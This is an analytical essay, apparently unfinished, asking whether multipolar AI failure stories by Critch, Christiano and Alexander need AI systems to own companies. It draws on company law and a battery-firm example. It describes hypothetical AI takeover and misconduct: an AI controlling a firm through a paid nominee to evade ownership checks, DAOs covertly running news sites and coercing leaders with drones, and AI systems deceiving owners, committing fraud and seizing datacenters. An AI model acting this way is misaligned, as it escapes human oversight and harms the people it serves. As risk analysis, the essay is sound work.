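# Do multipolar AI failure stories need AI systems to own and run companies?

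## Owning a firm, running a firm and acting for its owner

A multipolar failure story is an account of AI catastrophe in which many AI systems, firms or states interact and no single one is in charge. A unipolar scenario, by contrast, has one dominant actor, such as a lone AI system or the state that commands it. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes the Production Web, a well-known family of multipolar failure stories in which automated companies trade with one another until people can no longer stop them.

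Multipolar AI failure stories tend to leave out who owns the companies. The failures might depend on AI systems owning the companies, or they might happen the same way if humans held every share and the AI systems only worked for them. This matters for policy because a ban on AI ownership would be fairly simple to draft, but it could remove the danger, reduce it a little or have no effect on it, depending on how much the failures rely on AI ownership.

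Company law distinguishes between owning a company, running it and controlling it, which mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. We therefore need a few legal terms before answering the question.

### What an owner has

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Human beings (whom lawyers call natural persons) and companies are both legal persons. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, gives the example of a worker in General Motors' Chevrolet division, whose contract is with General Motors, not with the division or the supervisor who hired him. A company also has its own assets, which its creditors can claim. Under limited liability, they normally cannot also seize the private property of the company's owners.

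Shareholders own a corporation, and members own a limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible American form whose rules come largely from a private agreement. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, most states do not restrict who may own an LLC, and members may include corporations and other LLCs. One company can therefore own a second that owns a third, and an outsider may have to trace several layers of ownership to find a human owner.

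In Delaware, where many large American companies register, a company's board of directors manages the business or supervises those who do, under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. The company's bylaws or the board determine who becomes an officer, such as the chief executive. Shareholders do not run the business, but they elect the board, and holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without a reason. Some major transactions also need shareholders' consent, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains.

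Hansmann defines owners as the people who hold two rights, the right to control the firm and the right to its net earnings. By control he means formal control, the kind that comes with votes. He grants that in a large company with scattered shareholders the managers may in effect appoint themselves, and he still counts the shareholders as the owners. That is a sensible convention for an economist comparing types of firm. For the question about AI it hides too much, because the power that people exercise in practice is exactly what the failure stories are about. It helps to cut ownership into four parts:

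- title, meaning whose name stands in the share register or the LLC agreement;
- the right to decide what the firm does, directly or by choosing the people who decide;
- the right to the profits;
- the right to sell the firm or dissolve it.

De facto control is the power to decide what a firm does in practice, whatever the legal documents say. Whoever holds the formal right to decide often has de facto control too, but can gradually lose it without anyone signing anything.

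The four parts can also be held by different parties, or by no one. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* lets members with more than two thirds of the interest in the profits vote to dissolve an LLC, but a founder can remove that right in the company's agreement on the first day. In a nonprofit, the people who control the organization have no claim on its earnings. Hansmann calls such firms ownerless or, on another view, self-owned. So a company without a human owner may have no owner at all, rather than an AI system as its owner.

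### One battery maker, five versions

Suppose a Delaware corporation called Brandt Cells makes battery packs for electric bicycles and uses an AI system. Ruth Brandt is the only director and holds 60 percent of the shares, and two investors hold 20 percent each. An order goes out for $2 million worth of cathode powder, far more than the factory can use. The supplier delivers it and asks to be paid. An AI system can have five roles in a firm like this, and the answers to three questions differ somewhat from role to role: whom can the supplier sue, who receives the profits, and who can switch the system off?

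In the simplest case, the AI system is a tool. Ruth asks it for a sales forecast, the forecast is ten times too high, and she signs the order herself. The supplier can sue Brandt Cells but normally cannot take Ruth's house if the company runs out of money. Any profits go to the three shareholders. Ruth can cancel the software at any time and do her forecasts on paper.

Suppose instead that the system is an agent that signs within limits. Ruth has authorized it to place orders of up to $50,000 each with suppliers she has approved, and it places forty in one morning. The word "agent" has two meanings here. In computer science, an agent is software that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control, with the power to bind the principal to contracts. DeMott, in *Agency Law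 in Cyberspace*, concludes that a computer program can be neither agent nor principal, and that the law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, much like a typewriter or a fax machine. US statutes on electronic commerce do use the phrase "electronic agent" for a program that acts without an individual reviewing each step, but their definition of a person also excludes such programs.

If a human buyer had placed the forty orders, a court would ask whether he could reasonably have believed that Ruth consented. Probably he could not, whatever his instructions literally said, but the supplier might still win by showing that Brandt Cells itself had given the impression that he had such authority. There is less to argue about when a program places the orders. In an essay from around 2006, when such programs were crude, DeMott argued that the user is responsible for a malfunction even if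 neither user nor designer foresaw it. More recently, Air Canada likewise had to answer for a price that its customer-service software had promised a passenger, a case that Desai and Riedl (2026) mention in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. Powell, writing on the same body of law, expects truly autonomous systems to strain the idea that programs are mere instruments, but until that happens Brandt Cells would very likely have to pay.

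The profits still go to the shareholders, and Ruth can still shut the system out. Part of what makes someone a principal is the continuing power to give new instructions and to end the relationship. With software, Ruth can also impose technical limits, which Desai and Riedl argue may restrain an AI system more firmly than the law restrains a human agent. For example, the ordering interface could refuse any order that would take the day's total above a set amount. Ruth set a limit per order but forgot to limit the total, and gaps like this will be common.

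In the next version the system is the manager: it sets prices, chooses suppliers, plans the shifts and decides whom to hire, and Ruth reads a summary once a month. The powder was part of its plan to double output. The supplier again sues Brandt Cells. The two investors may also have a complaint against Ruth, since directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. They have no complaint against the system, which is not a person and has no duties that a court could enforce. Ruth may have a defence, because Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from officers, employees and other qualified persons. Whether that wording covers a report written by an AI system is open to argument.

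Ruth can legally switch the manager off with one instruction, and all four parts of ownership are where they were. But she needs to know when to do it, and Kolt (2026) warns that the usual remedies for an agent that misbehaves, such as monitoring and enforcement, might not work on AI agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. She also needs the factory to be able to run without the manager. If the supplier terms, the recipes for the cells and the next three months of schedules exist only in the system's files, switching it off stops the factory. De facto control has moved a long way from Ruth to the system, although the share register has not changed.

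In the fourth version, Ruth and the investors sell their shares to a man called Colin Marsh, who has never visited the factory. The money comes from a cryptocurrency wallet whose keys the AI system holds. Marsh receives a monthly fee to hold the shares, serve as the only director and sign what the system sends him. He is a nominee, a person who holds title or office on paper while someone or something else makes the decisions, and the AI system controls the company through him.

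Nominees have long made it hard for authorities to identify a company's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards on money laundering. Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), which explains FATF's approach for companies on that Caribbean island, says to look for the natural person on whose behalf the nominee is ultimately acting. The nominator, the party giving the orders, is by definition an individual, a group of individuals or a legal person. The AI system behind Marsh is none of these, so if an official asks Marsh which human he works for, there is no human he could correctly name.

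Little changes for the supplier, which sues Brandt Cells and perhaps tries suing Marsh as well. The profits go to Marsh as dividends, and he passes them on to the wallet. In law Marsh has the power to switch the system off, along with everything else, so he could dismiss it tomorrow and keep the company. A human cheated by a nominee could at least try the courts, but an AI system has no standing to sue Marsh for breaking his promise. It could place another company between itself and Marsh, and that company could sue, but that company would need a nominee too. Marsh stays obedient because of his fee, his ignorance of the business, and whatever else the system can offer him or threaten him with.

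In the last case, a legislature has allowed AI systems to hold shares, and the AI system holds all the shares in Brandt Cells. The supplier still sues Brandt Cells, and limited liability now protects the AI system's other property, as it once protected Ruth's house. The profits belong to the system, which can spend them on computing power or on buying the powder supplier. It can also sell the company or wind it up. Delaware's present rules would still require a human director, but a sole shareholder can remove her at any time.

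Nobody can now switch the system off as the company's owner. But creditors can still push Brandt Cells into bankruptcy, courts and regulators can intervene, and whoever runs the computers that host the system can shut it down. Its developer may have a say too. A law that lets a program own shares does not by itself stop someone from owning the program, and legislators would have to settle that separately.

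The supplier's position barely changes throughout, because there is always a company to sue. Humans receive the profits until Marsh arrives. But practical power over the system has already weakened under the manager, even though Ruth still holds every right she started with. Much of the disagreement about multipolar failure stories is about how much Ruth's unused rights are worth.

### What could keep an AI system from owning a firm

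An ownership barrier is anything that stops an AI system from holding assets or a company without a human behind it. Some of these barriers are legal. Courts will not treat a program as a person, and some statutes, such as Delaware's, allow only humans to sit on a company's board. Legal barriers last until a legislature changes the rule or a lawyer finds a way around it, and either can happen quickly.

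Financial barriers arise when banks, payment firms or insurers turn away a customer with no identifiable human behind it. These barriers stem from anti-money-laundering law. The Council of Europe's *Transparency and beneficial ownership* describes the aim of those rules as finding the ultimate natural person who exercises influence over a legal entity. Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022), a campaign group's suggested edits to the FATF's definitions, states that only a natural person can be an ultimate beneficial owner. But private firms do the checking, and they may refuse a strange customer whom the law would let them accept. A company can therefore be validly registered with the state and still be unable to open a bank account. The wallet and Colin Marsh are both ways around a financial barrier, but using Marsh means depending on him.

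Some barriers are practical and would remain even if all laws and banks allowed AI systems to run firms. The AI system may be bad at business. When the AI company Anthropic let its Claude model run a small office shop in 2025, people talked it into selling goods at a loss, according to press reports that Desai and Riedl cite. An AI system may also have no way to inspect a delivery or meet a fire inspector, and it runs on machines that belong to someone else. Better models reduce some of these barriers without any public decision.

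The barriers do not all affect the same roles. Incompetence would have spoiled Brandt Cells whether an AI managed it or owned it. The legal and financial barriers hinder only the system that hides behind Marsh and the system that wants the shares in its own name. They would have let the AI manager carry on as before, with Ruth reading her summary once a month.

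## Who owns the companies in the main failure stories

The best-known multipolar failure stories are blog posts that focus on competition and machine goals. They touch on ownership only in asides, such as a mention of a board or a word in quotation marks. In some of the stories, people own the automated companies until the end, while in others the human owners drop out early or are never mentioned. For each story, we can ask who legally owns the companies, who makes the decisions, who gets the profits, and whether any step of the plot requires an AI system to be the owner.

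### A battery company that loses its people

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A parent buys one of the cars to drive a child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants something beyond profit.

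Alexander then replaces the people in his company. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, replaces the inventor. Robots replace the workers, and a business-running algorithm replaces the chief executive. A company that cared only about profit could sensibly make all these changes. Alexander's company is now in the same position as Brandt Cells under its AI manager.

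Next, Alexander replaces the company's direct human owners with a venture capital fund that an algorithm controls. He also removes the car buyers, so the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. He then extends this to the whole economy, with automated banks lending to automated companies that build mines, railways and robot factories. Growth looks as healthy as it does today, but the economy no longer produces anything for people.

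But an algorithm can control a fund without owning it. Alexander describes a fund that might take your money and send you back more a couple of years later, with no human involved in between. Its customers make none of the decisions about what it buys, but they still have a claim on the profits. He calls the end result an economy of "robot capitalists", but this kind of robot capitalist is closer to a fund manager than to an owner. Alexander suspects that humans would always remain the "stockholders of last resort", though he asks in brackets whether that is right.

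Other passages come closer to companies with no human owner. In one, a company uses steel to make mining robots, which it sells for money, or for steel if the steel is cheap enough. A second company uses mining robots to produce steel, which it sells for money, or for robots if they are cheap enough. The two could supply each other forever and fill the universe with steel and robots that no person ordered. Alexander does not say who owns them. The owners could be human shareholders, but they would receive no dividends while the companies swapped all their output, so they would have an obvious reason to replace the management. The loop therefore requires owners who are absent or powerless, but it does not require an AI owner.

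Alexander thinks such a loop could form only by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones could sell to companies that sell to people, and so on, so every company should serve human demand directly or indirectly. But he worries that if each of a hundred layers departs slightly from the demand of the layer below it, the last one could end up far from anything a person would ask for. He mentions a small real accident in which two bidding algorithms drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

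Alexander also imagines a ride-sharing app that takes payment in Bitcoin. The app keeps a small cut, which it offers to anyone who supplies its computing power, and perhaps sends a little profit to the programmer who wrote it. A government could arrest the programmer, but Alexander thinks it could not destroy the business without arresting every driver and passenger. Here the software holds money and pays its own suppliers, and the lack of a human owner matters to the plot because the authorities have nobody to give orders to.

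Not every ownerless body in the essay is dangerous. For example, a philanthropist might set up an automated charity to support research in mathematics. Alexander is fairly relaxed about this because the charity would influence the economy only in proportion to its share of the money.

The essay most clearly requires non-human investors in a late passage about a superintelligent company with the goal of maximizing shareholder value. Alexander suggests that such a company might destroy South America for profit, even if that killed many of its shareholders. It might even destroy humanity if other parts of the automated economy would take over as investors. This condition requires something non-human to be able to provide capital after humans are gone. But this is a loose remark in a speculative essay, and no court would remain to decide who may hold stock after humanity was destroyed.

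Alexander thinks this future is less likely than one in which superintelligent AI emerges suddenly in a laboratory, before people have time to build an economy around it. His story assumes human-level AI, fast economic growth and no sudden explosion of intelligence in the near term, as Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* does, but drops Hanson's idea that software copies of human minds would do much of the work. Even on those assumptions, he guesses the first couple of years would not be so bad.

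### Human owners who lose their grip

Critch's post contains four versions of the Production Web, labeled 1a to 1d. Version 1a begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without the managers' involvement. Companies that do not use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry and sometimes replaces even the chief executive.

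Automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start trading with one another because they can negotiate faster than companies that still rely on people. New manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them. One company develops an assistant that writes software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

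People benefit for a while because the companies sell them goods very cheaply. But each company now roughly maximizes production in its own industry, and its exact objective is a large set of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves government auditors without a paper trail. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out.

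Critch mentions boards here but no shareholders. The board members are "concerned and overwhelmed" and cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Boards normally answer to shareholders, which suggests that people still own these companies, although Critch may not have considered the matter. The companies are immensely productive, and customers benefit through low prices, but he says nothing about dividends or anything else an owner would look for. Christiano later pressed him on this omission.

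No step in 1a requires an AI owner. The switch to digital currencies comes closest, because it lets the companies pay one another without a human-run bank, but a company with human shareholders can hold digital currency too. The companies gain independence at this point because outsiders can no longer follow their payments, which would be true whoever owned them.

In Version 1b, unlike 1a, software automates the engineers before the managers. Some companies use their coding assistants to create software that negotiates deals. Critch refers back to 1a for most of the rest, so presumably the companies still have boards.

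Version 1c is more useful for the question of ownership because the banks keep up. Some of them automate and keep the companies as customers. Governments require the companies to report regularly on what they spend, how the spending fits their business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or lose importance. When people call for a shutdown, governments find that it would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The plot would be the same if every company in 1c had a human beneficial owner on file at its bank.

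Critch retells the story to show what stays the same across the versions, which he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to reach the same outcome even if someone disrupts part of it, and agent-agnostic because it does not much matter who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there if different people take the lead, and someone who wanders off will usually rejoin the others.

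In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch expects any robust process to depend on a control loop, or feedback that keeps it on course. Here, the feedback is that faster producers displace slower ones, whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether the old banks automate or lose their customers. He therefore thinks correcting one AI system or shutting down one company would not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete.

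Even if it hardly matters who manages the companies, Critch's versions do not test whether it matters who owns them. In 1a to 1c, he changes which jobs go first and what happens to the banks but leaves the boards in place. In 1d, he changes who seems to own things, but he also changes the speed and the technology, so a comparison cannot isolate the effect of ownership.

In his closest parallel, two countries have systems that detect attacks and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction in one system starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, human officers watch the systems' output and have public instructions to retaliate if it shows an attack, and the malfunction still kills everyone. Shareholders who approved whatever their software recommended would add about as little safety as those officers. Unlike the officers, though, shareholders have no instructions to approve anything,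 and they usually have more than a few minutes to think.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, is more explicit about what happens to owners. Christiano researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. In the first part of his story, AI makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and goals that are hard to measure lose out. For example, a person's wealth on paper is easy to measure, but their effective control over resources is hard to measure. Companies pursue profit, eventually by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing.

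Investors in this world "own" shares (the quotation marks are Christiano's) in companies that grow more profitable. They sometimes try to use the proceeds to change the world, and eventually their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. They still have legal title to their shares and a right to the profits, and as far as Christiano tells us, they could still sell. But the right to the profits is worth little to them, because they can no longer do much with the money.

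In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. At first they behave well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Christiano writes that they may provide services that make money "for them and their owners", so the systems have owners. The phrase also suggests that the systems keep some of the money, but he does not explain how. Occasionally one fails badly, and an automated corporation might "just take the money and run". To do that, the AI needs access to the company's accounts and somewhere to send the funds, but it does not need to own the company.

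The final collapse probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together and people cannot recover. Christiano also describes a quieter ending in which military leaders give an order and find it ignored. He allows that AI systems might gain power legally, which could include buying companies, but he describes no purchases.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that the wording led readers to miss the robot armies. He said the AI systems end up controlling military power and "expropriating humanity". Expropriation means taking property from its owner, so on Shulman's reading humans still own a good deal when the AI systems take it by force. Christiano agreed that robot armies are important to the second part, but thinks people lose their chance to prevent the disaster before the armies appear.

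Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) shortly after Critch's post. An AI system is outer aligned if the objective people train it on matches what they really want. In this story AI systems run factories and warehouses, design new ones and choose which companies to invest in. People can no longer follow the reasoning, so they judge by results, such as Amazon's payments to its shareholders and the rising balances in their own accounts.

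The early failures are familiar kinds of fraud, such as a financial adviser putting a client's money into a Ponzi scheme or a factory colluding with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. People respond by training the systems with penalties for any fraud discovered later, which works well for some time. Meanwhile, the owners understand less and less. Most people do not know what their money is invested in, or why. Human chief executives mostly decide how to delegate to AI, and they can discuss their own companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points.

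For much of the story, people could still shut everything down. They don't because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant and because life is getting better in the meantime, and both reasons would apply no matter who owned the companies.

Two details suggest that some companies may have no human owners. Christiano refers once to "autonomous corporations", without saying whether anyone owns them. He also describes a period when drones can do harm that is very hard to attribute to any legal person, so every city needs automated defences. But society largely solves this problem by using surveillance and bookkeeping to ensure that someone is liable for the damage.

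The disaster comes later, when the machinery for detecting problems breaks down. AI systems disable sensors, seize datacenters and stop or kill people who try to intervene. They take control by force, without buying anything. Christiano presents this as a fairly unlikely combination in which alignment is harder and society handles AI more competently than he expects, but the outcome is still worse.

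### The version in which an AI system buys companies

Critch's version 1d takes little more than a year, and its main actors are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). In a DAO, computer programs manage the funds and apply the rules. These programs run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

On day 1, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a currency called GasCoin. It also releases free bargaining software that developers can use to build DAOs that trade in GasCoin. The DAOs search the web for businesses that could profit from dealing with each other, introduce them by email and take a cut through smart contracts, programs that carry out a deal's terms automatically. Five DAOs are running by day 30, and dozens by day 60. Critch never says who owns the DAOs or whether the developers gave themselves a share of the takings.

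Within about a week of starting to bargain, most DAOs are arranging to get computing power from human companies so they can improve their methods. The suppliers must be willing to deal with a customer that may not be a legal person, though advance payment would presumably reassure many.

By day 90, many DAOs can predict how human institutions, including the stock market, will behave, and some have begun their own AI research. One DAO sets up anonymous news sites and hides that a DAO runs them. Between days 90 and 100, some of these sites leak true information about companies, which makes the companies more willing to do business with DAOs. Other DAOs copy the method between days 120 and 180. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company through contracts, and the story includes no takeovers.

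Construction also begins in the first six months. DAOs make deals with mining and construction companies for raw materials and large, well-defended facilities, and manufacturers build machines mostly to the DAOs' own designs. Someone must own the sites, but Critch does not say who.

Between months 6 and 12, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies. It then hires roughly 100,000 carpenters to work with robots building free solar-powered homes. They build 10,000 houses a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of month 12, when robots are replacing the carpenters. Housing prices fall, and many homeowners receive free cars, yachts or new houses so that they won't press for regulation. The DAO also sets up robotic farms that feed a large part of humanity for free.

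At the start of year two, a news site announces that a DAO has persuaded every nuclear power to disarm. Armed drones have visited some of the leaders to pressure them. Three DAOs, including the one that built the houses, then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. The DAOs divide the planet into three sectors to avoid fighting one another, and humanity runs out of what it needs to survive, as in 1a.

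The purchase of the real estate companies is the most explicit case of AI ownership in any of these stories, but it may not be essential. The DAOs had already obtained minerals, machines and fortified buildings through contracts, and could perhaps have arranged for land and houses the same way. Legal title also matters much less once they have armed drones. They did, however, need to be able to hold money and make deals, which they do from the start.

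Critch leaves open the possibility that humans own the DAO. In that case, even the takeover would be an acquisition by investors with very good software, and those investors might have a legal right to stop the housing project.

### Two plots behind one phrase

The term "AI-run firms" therefore covers at least two plots. In one, humans own the companies but lose control of them in practice, because they cannot understand what the companies are doing or would fall behind competitors if they stopped. Versions 1a to 1c follow this plot, as do both of Christiano's stories and the first half of Alexander's. Much of this plot resembles gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any seizure of power. Christiano's stories, however, do end in seizures of power.

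In the other plot, the companies have no human owner, or none that anyone can find. Alexander's ride-sharing app is an example, and so is 1d if nobody owns the DAOs. In the first plot, people still have the legal authority to intervene, and the difficulty is getting them to see the danger and act in time. In the second, even a well-informed and determined public would have no shareholders to appeal to. A ban on AI ownership is aimed at the second plot and would leave most of the first unchanged.

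| Story | Who holds title | Who decides | Who gets the profits | Step that works only with an AI owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, battery company | Human shareholders, then a fund that an algorithm controls | Software, once the chief executive has gone | Shareholders, then probably the fund's human investors | None until the possible destruction of humanity, which assumes non-human investors |
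| Alexander, steel and mining robots | Not stated | Not stated; the companies follow simple trading rules | Nobody, while all the output goes into swaps | None, but any human owners must be absent or powerless |
| Alexander, ride-sharing app | Apparently nobody | The program | Suppliers of computing power, perhaps the programmer | The app holds and spends its own money |
| Critch, 1a and 1b | Probably human shareholders, since 1a has boards | Mostly software | Customers gain from low prices; dividends not mentioned | None |
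| Critch, 1c | Probably human shareholders, since boards remain | Mostly software, with automated banks | As in 1a | None |
| Critch, 1d | Not stated for the DAOs; one DAO holds controlling shares in real estate companies | The DAOs | The DAOs; any human share not stated | DAOs hold money and make contracts throughout; the share purchase may be replaceable |
| Christiano (2019), first part | Human investors | Increasingly AI systems | Human investors, on paper | None |
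| Christiano (2019), second part | Human owners, until they lose control | Increasingly AI systems | Owners and, in some unexplained way, the AI systems | None; the AI systems can use theft or force |
| Christiano (2021) | Human shareholders; "autonomous corporations" unexplained | AI systems, with human chief executives delegating | Human shareholders | None; the AI systems seize control |

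## The view that AI control is enough and ownership is not needed

One view is that ownership makes no difference. Human shareholders could own every company throughout and still lose control of the economy, because the outcome depends on who makes the decisions. Most of Critch's and Christiano's stories fit this view, but a story can only show that events might happen in a certain order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why they would. Its argument starts from ordinary economics and doesn't require any AI system to seek power or disobey anyone.

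### How people could lose influence and stay rich

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies serve people as long as production needs human workers, who then spend their pay on things that humans want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 percent of GDP has gone to paying for labor. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and you can pay for it because somebody pays you to work. People also steer the economy deliberately, for example by striking or boycotting a company, but those tactics only work if somebody needs their labor or their money.

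Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. An AI system that can do nearly all mental work would leave them no harder tasks to move on to. Wages might not fall at first. In the paper's simplified projection, they grow during early automation and collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks, so a period of good pay would not refute the argument.

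Firms would hand over decisions as well as tasks. An AI system may eventually choose investments and suppliers better and faster than a manager can, and a company that checks each choice will then fall behind one that doesn't. Copying a trained system takes only computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but almost nothing comparable for software. Workers and companies then stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer people able to take the work back.

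Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a scenario in which people stay wealthy but lose influence over the economy. Dividends, government payments or a basic income replace their wages, and the economy may grow very fast. But AI systems make a growing share of decisions, until almost all activity serves AI operations, such as vast computing centers whose calculations no human can understand. Ruth Brandt, who owned most of the battery company Brandt Cells, might receive larger dividends than ever while having less and less say over what the economy builds.

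Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers stop making resource-intensive goods for humans because other business pays better, and some necessities become impossible to buy even if entertainment stays cheap. Kulveit and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not estimate its likelihood.

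They also argue that the drift could occur even if each AI system followed its instructions. Ruth wants Brandt Cells to survive, so if her competitors delegate everything, an obedient system will recommend that she do the same. She might prefer that the whole industry slow down, but she can't make that happen by instructing her own software.

### Removing the AI system that owns itself

In the economic part of the paper, Kulveit and colleagues mention self-ownership only once, writing that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves" and citing *Ascended Economy?* for the idea. Nothing later in the argument relies on that claim. Employers replace workers because AI labor is cheaper, whoever owns the AI, and firms delegate because their competitors do. Under relative disempowerment, humans even still own capital, which is one of the ways they stay rich.

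Absolute disempowerment is harder to bring about when humans own the companies. Kulveit and colleagues write of AI systems that "command a growing share of economic resources", and an AI manager can command resources that belong to someone else. But suppose Brandt Cells, under its AI manager, outbids a nearby town for electricity. The company makes more batteries, and the profit goes to Ruth and her two investors, who can afford all the food and power they need. Townspeople who own no shares may become destitute. If this happened everywhere, it would be terrible for most of humanity, but a small group of humans would still receive the profits and could spend them on other humans if they chose.

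For the owners to go hungry too, something has to keep the profits from reaching them or make the money useless. The companies might reinvest everything, on advice that the owners cannot assess. The state might stop protecting owners, whose shares have value only to the extent that courts and police enforce their rights. Kulveit and colleagues give some reason to expect this. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, much as governments with large oil revenues do, and companies can use their wealth to influence the law. Or AI systems might take things by force, as they do in Christiano's stories.

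None of these requires an AI system to own anything, but each is an extra step beyond the basic argument about wages and competition. Without AI ownership, that argument alone supports a conclusion of relative disempowerment, but nothing further. Kulveit and colleagues do include restrictions on AI ownership among their proposals, although they expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps.

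### Shareholders who do not run the company

The idea that owners can lose control of a company they still own is much older than AI. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how ownership had separated from control in large American corporations. Many of these companies had so many shareholders that no single one held enough stock to influence how the company was run.

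A shareholder who owns 0.01% of a railroad and wins a campaign for better management gets 0.01% of the benefit but pays the full cost of the campaign. It makes more sense for him to sell his shares or sign the form that lets management vote on his behalf. The managers can then choose the directors whose job is to supervise them.

In a company like that, an AI system could gain control without any change in who owns the shares, because the managers already have control and can delegate it. Critch's overwhelmed boards would be one more stage in the separation of control from ownership that began a century ago.

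Two differences weaken this precedent. The managers in 1932 were people, with salaries to protect and a need for food and clean water, so power moved from one group of humans to another. Berle and Means were also describing owners who were too scattered to act, whereas Ruth can outvote everyone else at Brandt Cells. If she loses control, it will be because she cannot understand what her company is doing or cannot run it any other way. Still, the history shows that legal ownership and practical control can stay separate for a long time in companies that keep trading normally.

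### A hundred layers of delegation

Alexander's worry that human intent could fade across a hundred layers of companies comes without numbers, but we can put some in. Suppose each layer keeps 99 percent of the intent that reaches it. The share left after a hundred layers is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

So about 37 percent of the original intent survives, even though every layer did its job almost perfectly. The result is very sensitive to how much each layer keeps. If each keeps 99.9 percent, about 90 percent survives, and if each keeps 95 percent, less than 1 percent does. The loss would be the same if every company in the chain were a wholly owned subsidiary of the one before, with Ruth as the ultimate owner of them all.

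This toy model treats intent as a single quantity, assumes that every layer loses the same fraction of it, and does not allow one layer's mistake to cancel another's. Its most important assumption is that nobody ever compares the result with what the owner wanted. If someone checked with her after every ten layers and corrected every error, the loss would never exceed about 10 percent.

Real companies do get corrected, because customers complain and firms that lose money close, but these corrections work much better for some goals than others. If the hundredth company stops making a profit, somebody will notice fairly soon. If Ruth also wanted her suppliers to keep a river clean, that request could gradually get lost along the chain without affecting anyone's accounts. Christiano has the same worry about goals that are easy to measure.

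The same arithmetic applies to chains of human managers, and it does not show whether AI systems would do better or worse. They might pass on instructions more faithfully than people do, but they might also make adding layers so cheap that the chains grow much longer.

### Why landowners lost to mill owners

Owners could also lose influence because new wealth outgrows theirs. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. The landowners held most of the country's capital just when factories and railways needed it, which suggests that owning capital is not enough to stay in charge.

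A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything the farmer did not need to live on. But he did not know what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner paid an ordinary rent, kept the rest of the earnings and built more mills. Most of the growth went into assets like these, which the landowners had not bought and were poorly placed to judge. Many of the landowners' descendants are still rich, but their share of the economy shrank.

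People who now hold houses, pensions and index funds might be in a similar position if most future growth comes from computing power, AI systems or assets that do not exist yet. Index funds mostly buy companies that are already large and miss most start-ups. Small losses would add up in the same way as in the chain of delegation. If existing owners lose 1 percent of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they keep about 37 percent of their original share after a hundred rounds, although they may be far richer in absolute terms.

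The mill owner analogy seems to support the view that human ownership offers little protection, but it fits that view less well than Berle and Means do. The mill owners won because they could own mills. To do to humanity what the mill owners did to the landlords, AI systems would have to accumulate their own capital, so ownership would matter a great deal. If the law prevents this, human founders and investors will own the new data centers, and the analogy implies only that one human elite will replace another.

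The comparison holds in one respect. Just as the landlord could not judge a mill, an investor may be unable to judge an AI-run business that she legally owns, and would then have to rely on whoever runs it.

### Delegation inside human-owned companies today

Some of the best data on how companies delegate to AI comes from software development. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed an unnamed mid-sized software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within twelve months, officially measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

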